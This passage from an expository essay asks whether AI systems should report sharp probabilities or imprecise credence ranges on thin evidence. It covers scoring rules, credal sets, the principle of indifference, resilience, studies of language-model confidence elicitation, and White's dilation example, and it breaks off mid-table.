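# Should AI systems report sharp probabilities or imprecise credences when evidence is thin?

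## What a reported probability says and how it is scored

A probability report is a number that a forecaster attaches to a claim, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Weather services have issued such reports for decades, and AI systems now issue them when users ask how likely something is. Philosophers, statisticians and AI researchers disagree about what to report when the evidence is thin. Some hold that a single number is always the right answer, and others that a range, such as 20% to 70%, is more honest.

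Two coins illustrate the disagreement. An experimenter has tossed one of them ten thousand times, and it landed heads half the time. Nobody has ever tossed the other, and it may favour either side by any amount. An AI system that has to give a probability of heads on the next toss will most likely report 50% for both, although it has ten thousand observations of the first coin and none of the second.

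A *credence* is a degree of belief, usually measured from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A single number represents a *sharp* credence, while an *imprecise* credence requires a set of numbers, often an interval such as 0.2 to 0.7.

### Weight and balance of evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes described the difference between the coins in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence may raise or lower the probability of a claim, he wrote, but either way "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He called the amount of relevant evidence its *weight*. The *balance* of evidence is which way it points, and how strongly. The evidence is balanced for both coins, but there is a lot of it for the tested coin and none for the untested one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) adds that evidence can also balance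 because it conflicts, as when one witness swears that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable one that it favours tails.

The idea is older than Keynes. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, traces it to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who imagined a bag of red and black beans in unknown proportion. A sample that is half red suggests that half the bag is red, whether the sample contains 2 beans or 1,000, but only the larger sample gives much reason to rely on that estimate.

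Keynes assumed that weight always grows as evidence comes in, but Peden doubts it. In one of Peden's cases, an urn holds 90 red and 10 blue tickets, so the probability of drawing blue is 0.1. Then you learn that the draw will come from the top of the urn, where the share of blue tickets is somewhere between 0.2 and 1. You now have more evidence, but it pins the probability down less tightly. The disagreement seems to be partly about whether "weight" means the amount of relevant evidence, which rose in this case, or the precision with which the evidence fixes the probability, which fell. This report uses the first meaning, so greater weight does not always bring a more precise probability.

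Karl Popper thought that the two coins refuted the view of probability as degree of belief. In what he called the "paradox of ideal evidence", published in 1958, a believer starts at 1/2 for heads, sees a million tosses split evenly, and ends at 1/2, as if the tosses had been irrelevant. Stigler (2024), in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*, recounts the statistician Jimmie Savage's reply by letter. Savage agreed that the probability for the next toss is the same in both situations, but he did not find this startling and pointed out that the believer's other opinions differ. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 after the million tosses but not before them, and anyone who insisted on 1/4 beforehand would, he wrote, be a person "whose a posteriori opinions are not affected by evidence".

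Suppose the believer regards every possible bias of the untested coin as equally likely. Her probability of two heads is then the average of θ² over all biases θ from 0 to 1, which is 1/3. After k heads in n tosses, her probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so one toss that lands heads takes her from 1/2 to 2/3. On the tested coin, one more head takes her only from 0.5 to about 0.50005. This stability under new evidence is called *resilience*, and it gives defenders of sharp credences a real answer to Popper. The believer's full set of opinions, including her opinions about what she would think after further tosses, reflects the weight of her evidence, even though the single figure of 50% does not.

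### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims to which she gave 70% turn out to be true. Checking this takes many reports, since no single outcome can show that 70% was wrong.

Calibration does not distinguish the two coins either. Stigler compares a jar of perfectly fair coins with a jar of biased coins whose biases average one half. If someone tosses each coin only once before drawing another, the two jars produce the same statistics. A system that reports 50% for every toss is perfectly calibrated on both jars, even if it does not know which jar the coins come from.

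Nor does calibration require much knowledge. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every single morning is calibrated and of little use to anyone with a picnic to plan. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make this point about forecasts that rest on the historical record alone, which they describe as calibrated by construction but often lacking in "sharpness". They mean by this that the forecast is not concentrated on few outcomes. (The word has nothing to do with sharp credences. In the sense used here, a dull 50% is as sharp as 99%.)

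### How a score grades one number

A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a reported probability once the outcome is known. The most familiar is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who reports 0.7 gets (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. A bolder report of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

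Scoring conventions vary, which can confuse readers comparing papers. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats them as penalties. Gneiting and Raftery also sum the squared differences over all possible outcomes, which doubles the size of the score on a yes-or-no question compared with counting only one outcome.

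Suppose now that the forecaster believes the event has probability 0.7, and that she wants the lowest score she can expect. What should she report? Call her report r. She expects a penalty of (1 − r)² with probability 0.7 and of r² with probability 0.3:

expected penalty = 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = r² − 1.4r + 0.7 = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)²

Her report does not affect the 0.21. The squared term is zero if she reports 0.7 and positive otherwise, so she gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. The same algebra works for any belief p, with p(1 − p) in place of 0.21.

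| Report | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty for someone who believes 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster can minimize her expected penalty only by reporting her true belief. Rules that look reasonable often lack this property. Suppose the penalty is the absolute rather than squared difference between report and outcome. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports r then has an expected penalty of 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r. This falls as r rises, so she does best to report 1, even though she isn't certain. A rule that grades only whether the forecast was on the correct side of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper. Reporting 0.7 gives her the best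 expected score under that rule, but so does reporting 0.51 or 0.99.

The other standard strictly proper rule is the *logarithmic score*, which penalizes a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a report of 0.7 is 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. As with the Brier score, forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they actually hold. But a forecaster who gives probability 0 to an event that then happens receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

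For either coin, a report of 0.5 receives a Brier penalty of 0.25 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the score doesn't reflect the ten thousand tosses behind one of the reports. A question about two heads in a row would reveal the difference. The believer with the uniform opinion should report 1/4 for the tested coin and 1/3 for the untested one. If she reported 1/4 for both, she would expect an extra penalty of (1/3 − 1/4)², about 0.007, on the untested coin. That penalty is small for ignoring a large difference in evidence, and it applies only if someone asks such a question.

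### State, report and score

Arguments about honest probabilities often fail to distinguish the *state* a forecaster is in, the *report* she gives, and the *score* the report gets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between a belief, the elicitation of that belief, and the believer's introspective access to it. Any of these can go wrong even if the others don't.

A forecaster can have strategic reasons to report a probability other than his own. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, give the example of a bookmaker who must post a price at which he will either buy or sell a bet on some event. His own probability is 0.50, but he is confident that his customer's is 0.75. He therefore posts 0.70, a price based on what he thinks the customer believes, and the customer gladly buys a bet that the bookmaker values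 at only 0.50. The probabilist Bruno de Finetti came to prefer the Brier score to betting as a way of drawing out beliefs, partly because a forecaster who faces a scoring rule has no opponent to outguess.

Strict propriety gives a forecaster a reason to report her actual credence, but it does not directly make that credence fit the evidence. The 0.21 in the derivation is the penalty she *expects*. If events of this kind really happen 40% of the time, her average penalty for honestly reporting 0.7 will be 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. A forecaster who sees her scores may learn from them, and developers can train an AI system on them.

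The derivation also assumed that the forecaster has a single credence, 0.7, to put into the formula. If her credence is imprecise, she has no such number, and Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no real-valued score is strictly proper for reports of lower and upper probabilities.

### Where a language model's number comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts the methods researchers use to get confidence figures from such a model into three families.

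- **Token probabilities.** The researcher reads off the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. In a variant called P(True), the model sees its own answer again with the options "true" and "false", and the probability of the token for "true" is the confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses this method.
- **Stated numbers.** The prompt asks for a figure, for instance from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"), and the model writes one.
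- **Agreement over samples.** The model answers the same question many times with some randomness. If 7 of 10 answers agree, the confidence is 0.7.

Most of this work measures confidence that an *answer is correct*, which is narrower than the probability of an event in the world. Even for this narrower quantity, different methods give different results. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement across samples had the best Brier score and about twice the resolution (roughly, how well a measure separates right answers from wrong ones) of stated confidence, but took about ten times as much computation. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring the token probability. The average probability rose from 0.149 after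 a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether the token probability or the stated number looked better calibrated.

A model's reported probability depends heavily on how one elicits it. It is harder to tell whether a single state underlies the different reports, and the best evidence comes from coin flips. In BayesBench, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models up to 100 flips of a coin of unknown bias and read the probability they gave to heads on the next flip. The researchers could compare only this figure with the correct one, because a single number for the next flip does not reveal what probabilities, if any, the model assigns to the possible biases. The point Savage made to Popper therefore limits what the test can measure.

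Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, got around the limit by measuring how far a model's estimate moves when new evidence is added. They gave models 64 tosses as either a full record or a summary of the counts, which are the same evidence for an ideal reasoner. They then selected cases where a model's two estimates agreed to within 0.02 and added the same sixteen new tosses to both. In four of six models, the summary estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the record estimate. In a fifth, the record estimate moved 2.5 times as far as the summary estimate, and in the sixth the two moved alike. Across nine models, the 64 tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 observations when given as a record and 9 to 151 when given as a summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

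Li and colleagues conclude that these models store an answer but not the weight of evidence behind it, which they work out again each time by re-reading the text. Models do better when they reason in writing first. Three of the models that wrote out the counts before answering treated the 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67 observations in either form, and the commercial models Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came out near 64. These results concern coin tosses given in a prompt and may not apply to what a model has learned in training about, say, the chance of a coup. Still, they make it risky to assume that a model which reports 50% has a well-defined internal weight of evidence that a better question would reveal.

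A view about which belief states are rational does not settle what an AI system should report about the untested coin, or about any other question on which it knows next to nothing. Someone who agrees with Savage that a rational state is always a single probability function can still want the report to include more than one number from that function. If thin evidence instead calls for an imprecise state, as others believe, they have to explain how anyone could check or reward an honest report of it.

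## Credal sets and the case for them when evidence is thin

A *probability function* assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every claim a believer has an opinion on, following the rules of probability. For instance, the numbers for a claim and its denial add up to 1. On the standard view, one such function represents everything a rational person believes about uncertain matters. Those who think thin evidence calls for imprecision replace the single function with a set of them, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a *credal set*. The *lower probability* of a claim is the smallest number that any function in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. Someone with an imprecise credence of 0.2 to 0.7 in rain tomorrow has a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.7.

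### A committee of sharp opinions

Philosophers often picture a credal set as a committee. Each member assigns a sharp probability to every claim, and the believer holds only the opinions that all the members share. In a handbook chapter called *Imprecise Probabilities*, Anna Mahtani gives an example, written years ahead, about snow in London in 2026. Suppose the members' probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.4 for snow on New Year's Day, and between 0.01 and 0.05 for snow on Midsummer's Day. They all think snow is more likely on New Year's Day, so the believer does too. But some members put the probability of snow on New Year's Day above 0.3 and others put it below, so whether the believer's own credence is above 0.3 is indeterminate, rather than merely unknown to her.

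The range for a claim fixes the range for its denial. If rain has a range of 0.2 to 0.7, a dry day has a range of 0.3 to 0.8, because any member of the set that assigns 0.7 to rain assigns 0.3 to a dry day. But the ranges leave out much of what the set contains about how different claims are related.

If the untested coin is tossed twice and the committee includes every possible opinion about its bias, the probability of heads on each toss ranges from 0 to 1. This range is *vacuous*, meaning that it rules nothing out. Yet all the members agree that the second toss is exactly as likely to land heads as the first, and that the probability of getting one head and one tail is at most 1/2. A member who is sure that the bias is θ puts that probability at 2θ(1 − θ), which is never more than 1/2, and a member who is unsure of the bias averages such values. Nobody could recover these points of agreement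 from the two ranges alone, because the ranges would be the same if the second toss were certain to come out opposite to the first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns against treating the range of probabilities for a claim as the believer's full attitude to the claim. The warning matters most for *dilation*, in which the range widens no matter what an observation shows.

### Things that resemble a credal set

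Statisticians compute a *confidence interval* from a sample, using a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated uses, usually 95%. For the coin with 5,000 heads in ten thousand tosses, the 95% interval for the bias runs from about 0.49 to 0.51. The untested coin has no confidence interval because there is no sample, but a person can still have a credal set about it. A credal range also has no percentage attached, so someone whose range for rain is 0.2 to 0.7 isn't claiming 95% confidence that the right probability lies inside it.

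A probability distribution over probabilities also differs from a credal set. Someone who considers every bias of an untested coin equally likely has second-order uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which probability is right. But she gives each possible bias a weight, and the weighted average is 1/2, so her credence in heads is sharp. A credal set doesn't weight its probabilities, so it has no weighted average to serve as a sharp credence.

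Why not give every committee member an equal vote and take the average anyway? One cost is that averaging can destroy something on which all the members agree. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one member gives each of two claims a probability of 1/3 and regards them as independent, and another gives each 2/3 and also regards them as independent. Their probabilities for both claims being true are 1/9 and 4/9, which average 5/18. The averaged probability of each claim is 1/2, however, so independence would require 1/4. The averaged opinion treats the claims as related although neither member does. (Levi wanted every credal set to include all averages of its members, as possible ways of settling their conflict, and that requirement runs into the same trouble.)

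Vague wording does not always come from an imprecise credence. A forecaster who calls rain "fairly likely" may have a credence of exactly 0.7 and be speaking loosely. Vagueness also differs from lack of specificity in evidence. Learning that a coin's bias is "about 2/3" is vague but quite specific, while learning that it lies somewhere between 2/3 and 1 is clear but not very specific.

Levi distinguishes two reasons why a believer may be unable to name a number, and this distinction causes the most confusion. She may have a sharp credence that she cannot introspect well, or she may have no sharp credence at all. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, compares the first case to weighing a marble with poor scales and the second to weighing a cloud, whose mass would be somewhat unsettled even with perfect equipment. As an example of the first case, Lyon asks for the probability that 1,000 fair coin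 tosses will give exactly 425 heads, and allows five seconds. Most people will say something like "less than 1%". With more time, they could have worked out the exact answer, which is roughly one in three million.

Levi called a credence "imprecise" when it has a precise value that we can't fully pin down, and "indeterminate" when it has no precise value. Most of the later literature uses "imprecise" for the second kind, which is the kind at issue here. The mathematician I. J. Good is often read as holding that each of us has a "black box" containing a precise probability function, from which we get only comparisons, such as that one thing is likelier than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* suggests that Good may have meant the box only as a device for calculation. Levi did not assume such a box. He wrote that declining to name a number can come from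 "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Language models give different figures under different prompts, but this variation alone does not show whether a model has a precise credence it can't fully pin down, an unsettled one, or neither.

### The argument from evidence

Some defenders of credal sets claim only that imprecise credences are permissible. Others, including the philosopher James Joyce, hold that thin evidence requires them. Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a 2010 paper that argues the opposite, quotes Joyce's summary that they are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". The argument for the stronger claim runs roughly as follows:

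1. A credence should match the evidence, and in particular should be no more definite than the evidence is.
2. Some evidence is so unspecific that it favours no single number over the alternatives.
3. So on such evidence no single number is warranted, and the credence should take in all the numbers that the evidence leaves open.

Elga supplied the standard example for the second premise. A stranger on the street pulls things out of a bag: a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next thing will be toothpaste? Carr (2019) defends sharp credences in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, but grants that the evidence does not obviously favour 0.44 over 0.78 or 0.21.

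Keynes had already denied that every probability has a numerical value. For some pairs of probabilities, he wrote, "no comparison of magnitude is possible". He took probability to be a logical relation between evidence and conclusion, so it is unclear whether he would have accepted credal sets as a model of belief. But if that relation has no numerical value in some cases, then careful thought cannot find one, and the second premise is true.

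Evidence can also settle some probabilities and leave others open. Suppose it supports a probability of 0.6 for one claim and 0.7 for another, but doesn't show how the claims are related. The probability that both are true can't exceed 0.6, the smaller of the two. It also can't be below 0.3, because the two probabilities add up to 1.3 and the excess over 1 must be overlap. Anyone who answers 0.42, the product, has assumed that the claims are independent. This case seems to support imprecise credences better than the jellyfish case does, because it shows exactly which assumption the sharp number depends on.

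The first premise has less support. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argued in 1983 that people with a sharp credence in everything are not "giving evidence its due". He thought sharpness was the wrong ideal even for a believer with unlimited powers of calculation. The statistician Peter Walley, whose *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) did much to establish the field's name, thought that with little information no reasoning, "no matter how clever or thorough", could be expected to reveal a most probable hypothesis. Both state the premise more than they argue for it. Lyon calls the matching principle "eminently plausible", assumes it, and reports knowing of no argument for or against it. Subjectivists in the tradition of de Finetti would reject it, since they let a believer adopt any coherent opinion that fits the evidence.

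Joyce makes a better case in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010) by working out what a sharp opinion commits its holder to. If someone will toss the untested coin a hundred times, the uniform opinion gives every number of heads from 0 to 100 the same probability, 1/101. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, which is 1/606 greater than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Anyone who holds the uniform opinion must therefore conclude that it would be a mistake to bet on the die instead. Joyce thinks a person who knows nothing about the coin doesn't know enough to conclude this, and it is hard to disagree.

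The simplest proposal is that an imprecise credence should be just wide enough to cover every chance the evidence leaves open. The philosopher Roger White, who states this view without endorsing it, calls it the *chance grounding thesis*. If all you know is that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.2 and 0.8, your credence in heads should range from 0.2 to 0.8, and for the untested coin it should range from 0 to 1.

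Mahtani describes a case in which the thesis goes wrong. Someone draws the coin at random from a bag in which every coin biased towards heads has a partner equally biased towards tails. The coin's chance of heads may be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, so the thesis requires the whole range, even though drawing a coin from such a bag and tossing it gives heads half the time. Joyce's 2010 version avoids this by requiring the full range only when the limits on the chance are all the relevant evidence you have, so it permits a sharp 0.5 for this coin.

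Sharp and imprecise believers can differ in how they compare the two coins. A sharp believer with a credence of 0.5 in heads for both coins regards them as equally likely to land heads. If the tested coin is replaced with one that lands heads 51% of the time, she must think the new coin is more likely to land heads than the untested one. The imprecise believer's committee is divided about the untested coin both before and after the change, so she has no view about which coin is more likely to land heads. She has suspended judgement rather than judged the coins equally likely, since a small improvement would have broken a tie.

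The width of a range also measures how much the evidence leaves open. It equals 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of a claim and its denial. For rain at 0.2 to 0.7, this is 1 − (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.5. For any sharp credence it is 0, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Huber with observing that using sharp credences therefore amounts to claiming that evidence always bears fully on everything. The width does not measure the weight of evidence, although Walley tentatively suggested using it that way. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other provide plenty of evidence but leave a wide range, while the coin from Mahtani's bag can have a sharp probability of 0.5 even though nobody has ever tossed it.

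### Picking 50% by symmetry

Many defenders of sharp probabilities would say that the untested coin poses no problem. The evidence favours neither heads nor tails, so each gets 50%. This follows from the *principle of indifference*, on which two possibilities should get equal probability if you have no more reason to believe one than the other. On this view, a credence of 0.5 is suspension of judgement, because it favours neither outcome.

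But possibilities can be divided up in more than one way. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* retells the best-known illustration, from Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. How likely is the next cube to have a side of 1 cm or less?

- By length, the sides run from 0 to 2 cm, and 1 cm is halfway. The probability is 1/2.
- By volume, the cubes run from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres. A cube with a side of 1 cm has a volume of 1, an eighth of the way. The probability is 1/8.

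Equal probabilities over the area of a face give 1/4. All three descriptions pick out the same cubes, and a person who knows nothing about the lengths knows nothing about the volumes, since each determines the other. The same problem arises in climate science, where modellers can describe the same feature of a cloud by how long ice stays in it or by how fast the ice falls. One goes up as the other goes down, so equal probabilities over one give unequal probabilities over the other.

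One repair is to apply indifference only to the most specific possibilities. The course notes *HPS 0628 Paradox* discuss this under the name "finest partition". It helps with two coins, where the four sequences of heads and tails are more specific than "no heads", "one head" and "two heads". It doesn't help with the cubes, because lengths and volumes describe them equally specifically. The jellyfish case is worse, since nobody has a list of the things a stranger might have in a bag.

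A credal set that contains every possible opinion about the cubes gives a range of 0 to 1 for the probability that a side is 1 cm or less, whichever description one uses. So it treats ignorance of length and volume alike, as it should, but the range is vacuous. A smaller set, with only three opinions, one uniform in length, one in area and one in volume, would give a range of 1/8 to 1/2, but nothing known about the factory supports those three opinions over all the others.

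The coin is an easier case than the cubes for defenders of sharp credences, because it has only two outcomes and it is hard to find a description under which heads and tails are not on a par. Carr thinks 0.5 is the obvious credence even without a general principle of indifference, and suspects that anyone who had to bet on the coin would bet accordingly.

### Resilience as a record of weight

Defenders of sharp probabilities can answer the charge that 50% conceals the weight of evidence as they answered Popper, by pointing to resilience. Beta distributions over a coin's bias make this reply exact. A believer whose opinion is *Beta(a, b)* gives heads on the next toss a probability of a/(a + b). She adds 1 to a for each head she sees and 1 to b for each tail. If she starts from the uniform opinion, Beta(1, 1), and sees 999 heads and 999 tails, she ends up with Beta(1000, 1000).

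Both opinions give heads a probability of 50%, but seeing one head moves the first to about 67% and the second only to 50.02%. Describing this difference does not require a set of probabilities.

In one respect a single distribution records more than a range does. The *Historical appendix* describes three tennis matches from the work of Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. In the first, the players are evenly matched; in the second, you have never heard of either player; in the third, you know that one player is far better but not which. Someone with sharp probabilities can give the player who serves first a 50% chance of winning each match and still distinguish the three. Her opinion about that player's chance is concentrated near 50% in the first match, spread widely in the second, and split between the extremes in the third. A range distinguishes the first match from the other two, but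 not those two from each other, because it runs from near 0 to near 1 in both. Carr similarly argues that a set records which chances are possible but not how confident the believer is in each.

But defenders of imprecise credences have a good answer that uses the same family of opinions. Symmetry between heads and tails requires a and b to be equal but doesn't determine how large they are.

| Opinion about the bias | Heads on the next toss | After one head | After ten heads in a row |
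|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 75% | 95.5% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 66.7% | 91.7% |
| Beta(10, 10) | 50% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Beta(1000, 1000) | 50% | 50.02% | 50.2% |

All four are symmetric. A person who has never seen the untested coin tossed has no evidence that tells her to move to 75% after one head rather than to 67% or 52%. So the resilience of her 50% depends not only on how much evidence she has but also on a starting opinion she had to choose without evidence. Joyce complains that sharp credences commit people to "very specific inductive policies", as the table illustrates. The choice hardly matters with a lot of data, but the dispute is about what to do with very little. Defenders of sharp credences can answer that anybody who wants to learn from experience needs some policy for doing so, and a believer with a vacuous range has serious trouble learning.

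A second reply is that a belief can be unstable and still determinate, so low resilience is not the same as suspended judgement. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay against sharp credences, makes this distinction. Someone with a Beta(1, 1) opinion expects to revise her 50% drastically, but for now she ranks heads on the untested coin below heads on a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, exactly as a person with ten thousand observations would. If thin evidence leaves that comparison open, resilience does not capture what is missing, though it may still be worth reporting.

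### Uncertainty about what to believe

Carr goes further than the resilience reply. Joyce thinks the believer's state of opinion should be the whole set of probability functions that might fit the evidence about the stranger's bag. On Carr's view, the believer should keep one sharp function, which includes opinions about which of those candidates the evidence supports. She might then have a credence of 0.4 in toothpaste while being very unsure that 0.4 is the rational credence.

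A person might have good evidence that she tends to be overconfident on some topic and equally good evidence that she tends to be underconfident on it. She then has no reason to move her credence in either direction, but she has good reason to doubt that it is right. Carr proposes that imprecise evidence, if there is such a thing, always calls for this kind of doubt.

The proposal gives Carr an answer to Joyce's question about the die. A believer with the uniform opinion has a credence of 17/101 in fewer than 17 heads. If asked whether her evidence justifies a number that specific, she can say that she doesn't know. She also need not think that betting on the die would clearly be a mistake, because whether it is depends on the credence she ought to have, and she is unsure what that is.

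Carr also rejects the charge that sharp credences claim too much knowledge. Someone who says that her credence in heads is exactly 0.5 is reporting precisely how far she will rely on heads in her reasoning and decisions, not describing the coin. She can add without contradiction that she has no idea what the coin's chance of landing heads is and doubts that it is 0.5. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson, whom Carr quotes, compare a sharp credence on imprecise evidence to reading 4:03 on a digital clock and believing that the time is 4:03 and 36 seconds. The comparison is fair for somebody who is *certain* that the coin's chance is 0.5, but it less clearly applies to somebody who is merely as confident of heads as of tails.

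Philosophers disagree about whether a credence can be about the believer alone. On a rival view, to have a credence in a claim is to think that the evidence makes it probable to a certain degree. Lennertz, in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends that view against a difficult case, in which you know that your evidence either strongly supports a claim or strongly supports its negation, but you don't know which. A middling credence seems right, even though you are sure that the evidence does not support the claim to a middling degree. If Lennertz's defence succeeds, a credence of 0.5 involves a thought about the evidence, and Carr cannot treat its precision as purely psychological.

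Carr also argues against the step from the second premise to the conclusion. Suppose you promise someone £100 if he wears neon yellow trousers to a lecture, and he arrives in trousers that are borderline neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether you owe him the money, but it does not follow that you ought to pay him in some indeterminate way. Similarly, the evidence may leave it indeterminate which sharp credence is rational without requiring an indeterminate credence.

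That blocks the inference as it stands, but the analogy is imperfect. A payment cannot be indeterminate, whereas a credal set is meant to describe a state that a believer could be in. Carr is not convinced that this description is clear enough, and points out that philosophers have no agreed account of what imprecise credences are psychologically or how they would show up in behaviour.

Carr's believer has no way to arrive at her number. Carr declines to supply one, arguing that a view that tells people to withhold judgement about which credence is rational would undermine itself by naming that credence. Carr mentions that the believer could average the credences that might be rational, weighting each by how likely it is to be the right one. But she may be just as unsure of the weights, and of how to weight the possible weights. Carr's view may be good enough as an account of a rational state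 of mind, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has to write down a figure for the jellyfish case.

### Are the end points arbitrary too?

Ranges face the same difficulty, which is Carr's main objection to them. If no evidence could justify a credence of 0.44 over one of 0.45, it is hard to see what evidence could justify a range of 0.2 to 0.8 over one of 0.2 to 0.80001. Good discussed this problem in 1962, and Walley admitted that a credal set, taken as a complete account of someone's opinions, needs "the same kind of precise discriminations as the Bayesian theory". He usually treated his own sets as incomplete descriptions, which may stop at 0.8 only because nobody has asked the believer further questions. Someone who thinks the evidence itself requires a certain range cannot give that answer.

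Defenders could say that several ranges are permissible and the believer may choose any of them, but then it is hard to see what was wrong with letting her choose among several sharp credences. They could instead use the vacuous range, from 0 to 1, whenever the chances are unknown. But people hardly ever know the chances of the things they are uncertain about, so almost every uncertain credence would be vacuous, and nobody could be more confident of one ordinary prediction than of another. We can rule out some chances, such as a 90% chance of heads for an everyday coin, but this does not help much because no exact point separates the chances we can rule out from those we can't.

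The natural remedy is to drop the set's sharp boundary and let some probabilities belong to it more fully than others, with those near the middle counting for more than those at the extremes. Carr objects that weighting probabilities by how well they fit the evidence looks very like having credences about which probability the evidence supports, and a believer who has those credences can be perfectly sharp. If Carr is right, the improved credal set is Carr's own view in more complicated notation.

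That conclusion depends on reading the weights as probabilities, and they don't have to be read that way. Gärdenfors and Sahlin assign each probability function a degree of reliability and then consider only the functions above some threshold. This requires only an ordering from more to less reliable, and one can't calculate an average from an ordering. Their believer is therefore not reduced to a single sharp probability function. She does have to choose a threshold, which again raises the question of why it should be there and not slightly higher. Carr does not claim to have ruled out every way of avoiding the conclusion.

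Lyon answers that a credal set is a precise model of something that is usually vague, just as a line on a weather map is a precise model of the edge of a cloud. Nobody thinks the cloud stops exactly at the line, so nobody should ask for evidence that the credence stops at 0.8 and not at 0.80001. This is sensible, but a defender of sharp credences can also say that 0.44 might be an equally idealized model of a credence somewhere in that region. Lyon's answer is convincing only if the credence is spread over a range to begin with, which the evidential argument is supposed to show.

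The objection applies to some cases more than others. Lyon describes an urn of 100 balls, 30 of them black and the other 70 red or blue in unknown proportion. The range for drawing a blue ball is 0 to 0.7, and neither end is arbitrary because both follow from the count. A sharp 0.35 requires an assumption about how the red and blue balls divide. Similarly, if we know the probabilities of two claims but not how the claims are related, arithmetic limits the probability that both are true. The evidence about the stranger's bag sets no limits, so a range of 0.2 to 0.8 is as arbitrary as a sharp 0.44. Most questions that people ask forecasters, about wars, prices or elections, look more like the bag than the urn.

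## How sets of probabilities respond to new evidence

A believer with a single probability function learns by *conditioning*. When she learns that E is true, her new probability for a claim is her old probability that the claim and E are both true, divided by her old probability of E. The standard rule for a credal set drops any member that gave E a probability of 0, because the division would be undefined, and conditions each remaining member on E. The results make up the new credal set.

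Suppose a forecaster's probabilities for rain tomorrow range from 0.2 to 0.7, and then the barometer falls. Under every probability function in her credal set, a fall is twice as likely before rain as before a dry day. The odds on rain therefore double under each function, which raises the lowest probability from 0.2 to 0.33 and the highest from 0.7 to 0.82. Ten independent signs of the same strength would multiply the original odds by 1,024 and narrow the range to between 0.996 and 0.9996. On the usual account, credal sets learn this way. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes the probabilities as often converging as evidence accumulates.

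But the same rule can widen a range no matter what the observation shows, and it can leave a range of 0 to 1 unchanged however much evidence comes in.

### White's painted coin

Roger White published the best-known example of widening in 2010. Let X be a claim you know little about, so that your probabilities for it range from 0.1 to 0.9. A friend who knows whether X is true takes a coin that you know to be fair and paints over both sides. She writes X on one side and not-X on the other, with the true one on the heads side. She tosses the coin, and it lands with X showing. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

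Before the toss, every member of your credal set gave heads a probability of 0.5. Take a member that gives X a probability of x and regards the toss as independent of whether X is true. X can end up showing in two ways:

- X is true and the coin landed heads, which has probability x/2.
- X is false and the coin landed tails, which has probability (1 − x)/2.

These add up to 1/2, so the member's probability of heads, given that X shows, is x/2 divided by 1/2, which is x. If not-X shows, the coin landed heads only if X is false, and the same calculation gives 1 − x.

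| Member's probability for X | Heads before the toss | Heads if X shows | Heads if not-X shows |
|---|---|---|---|
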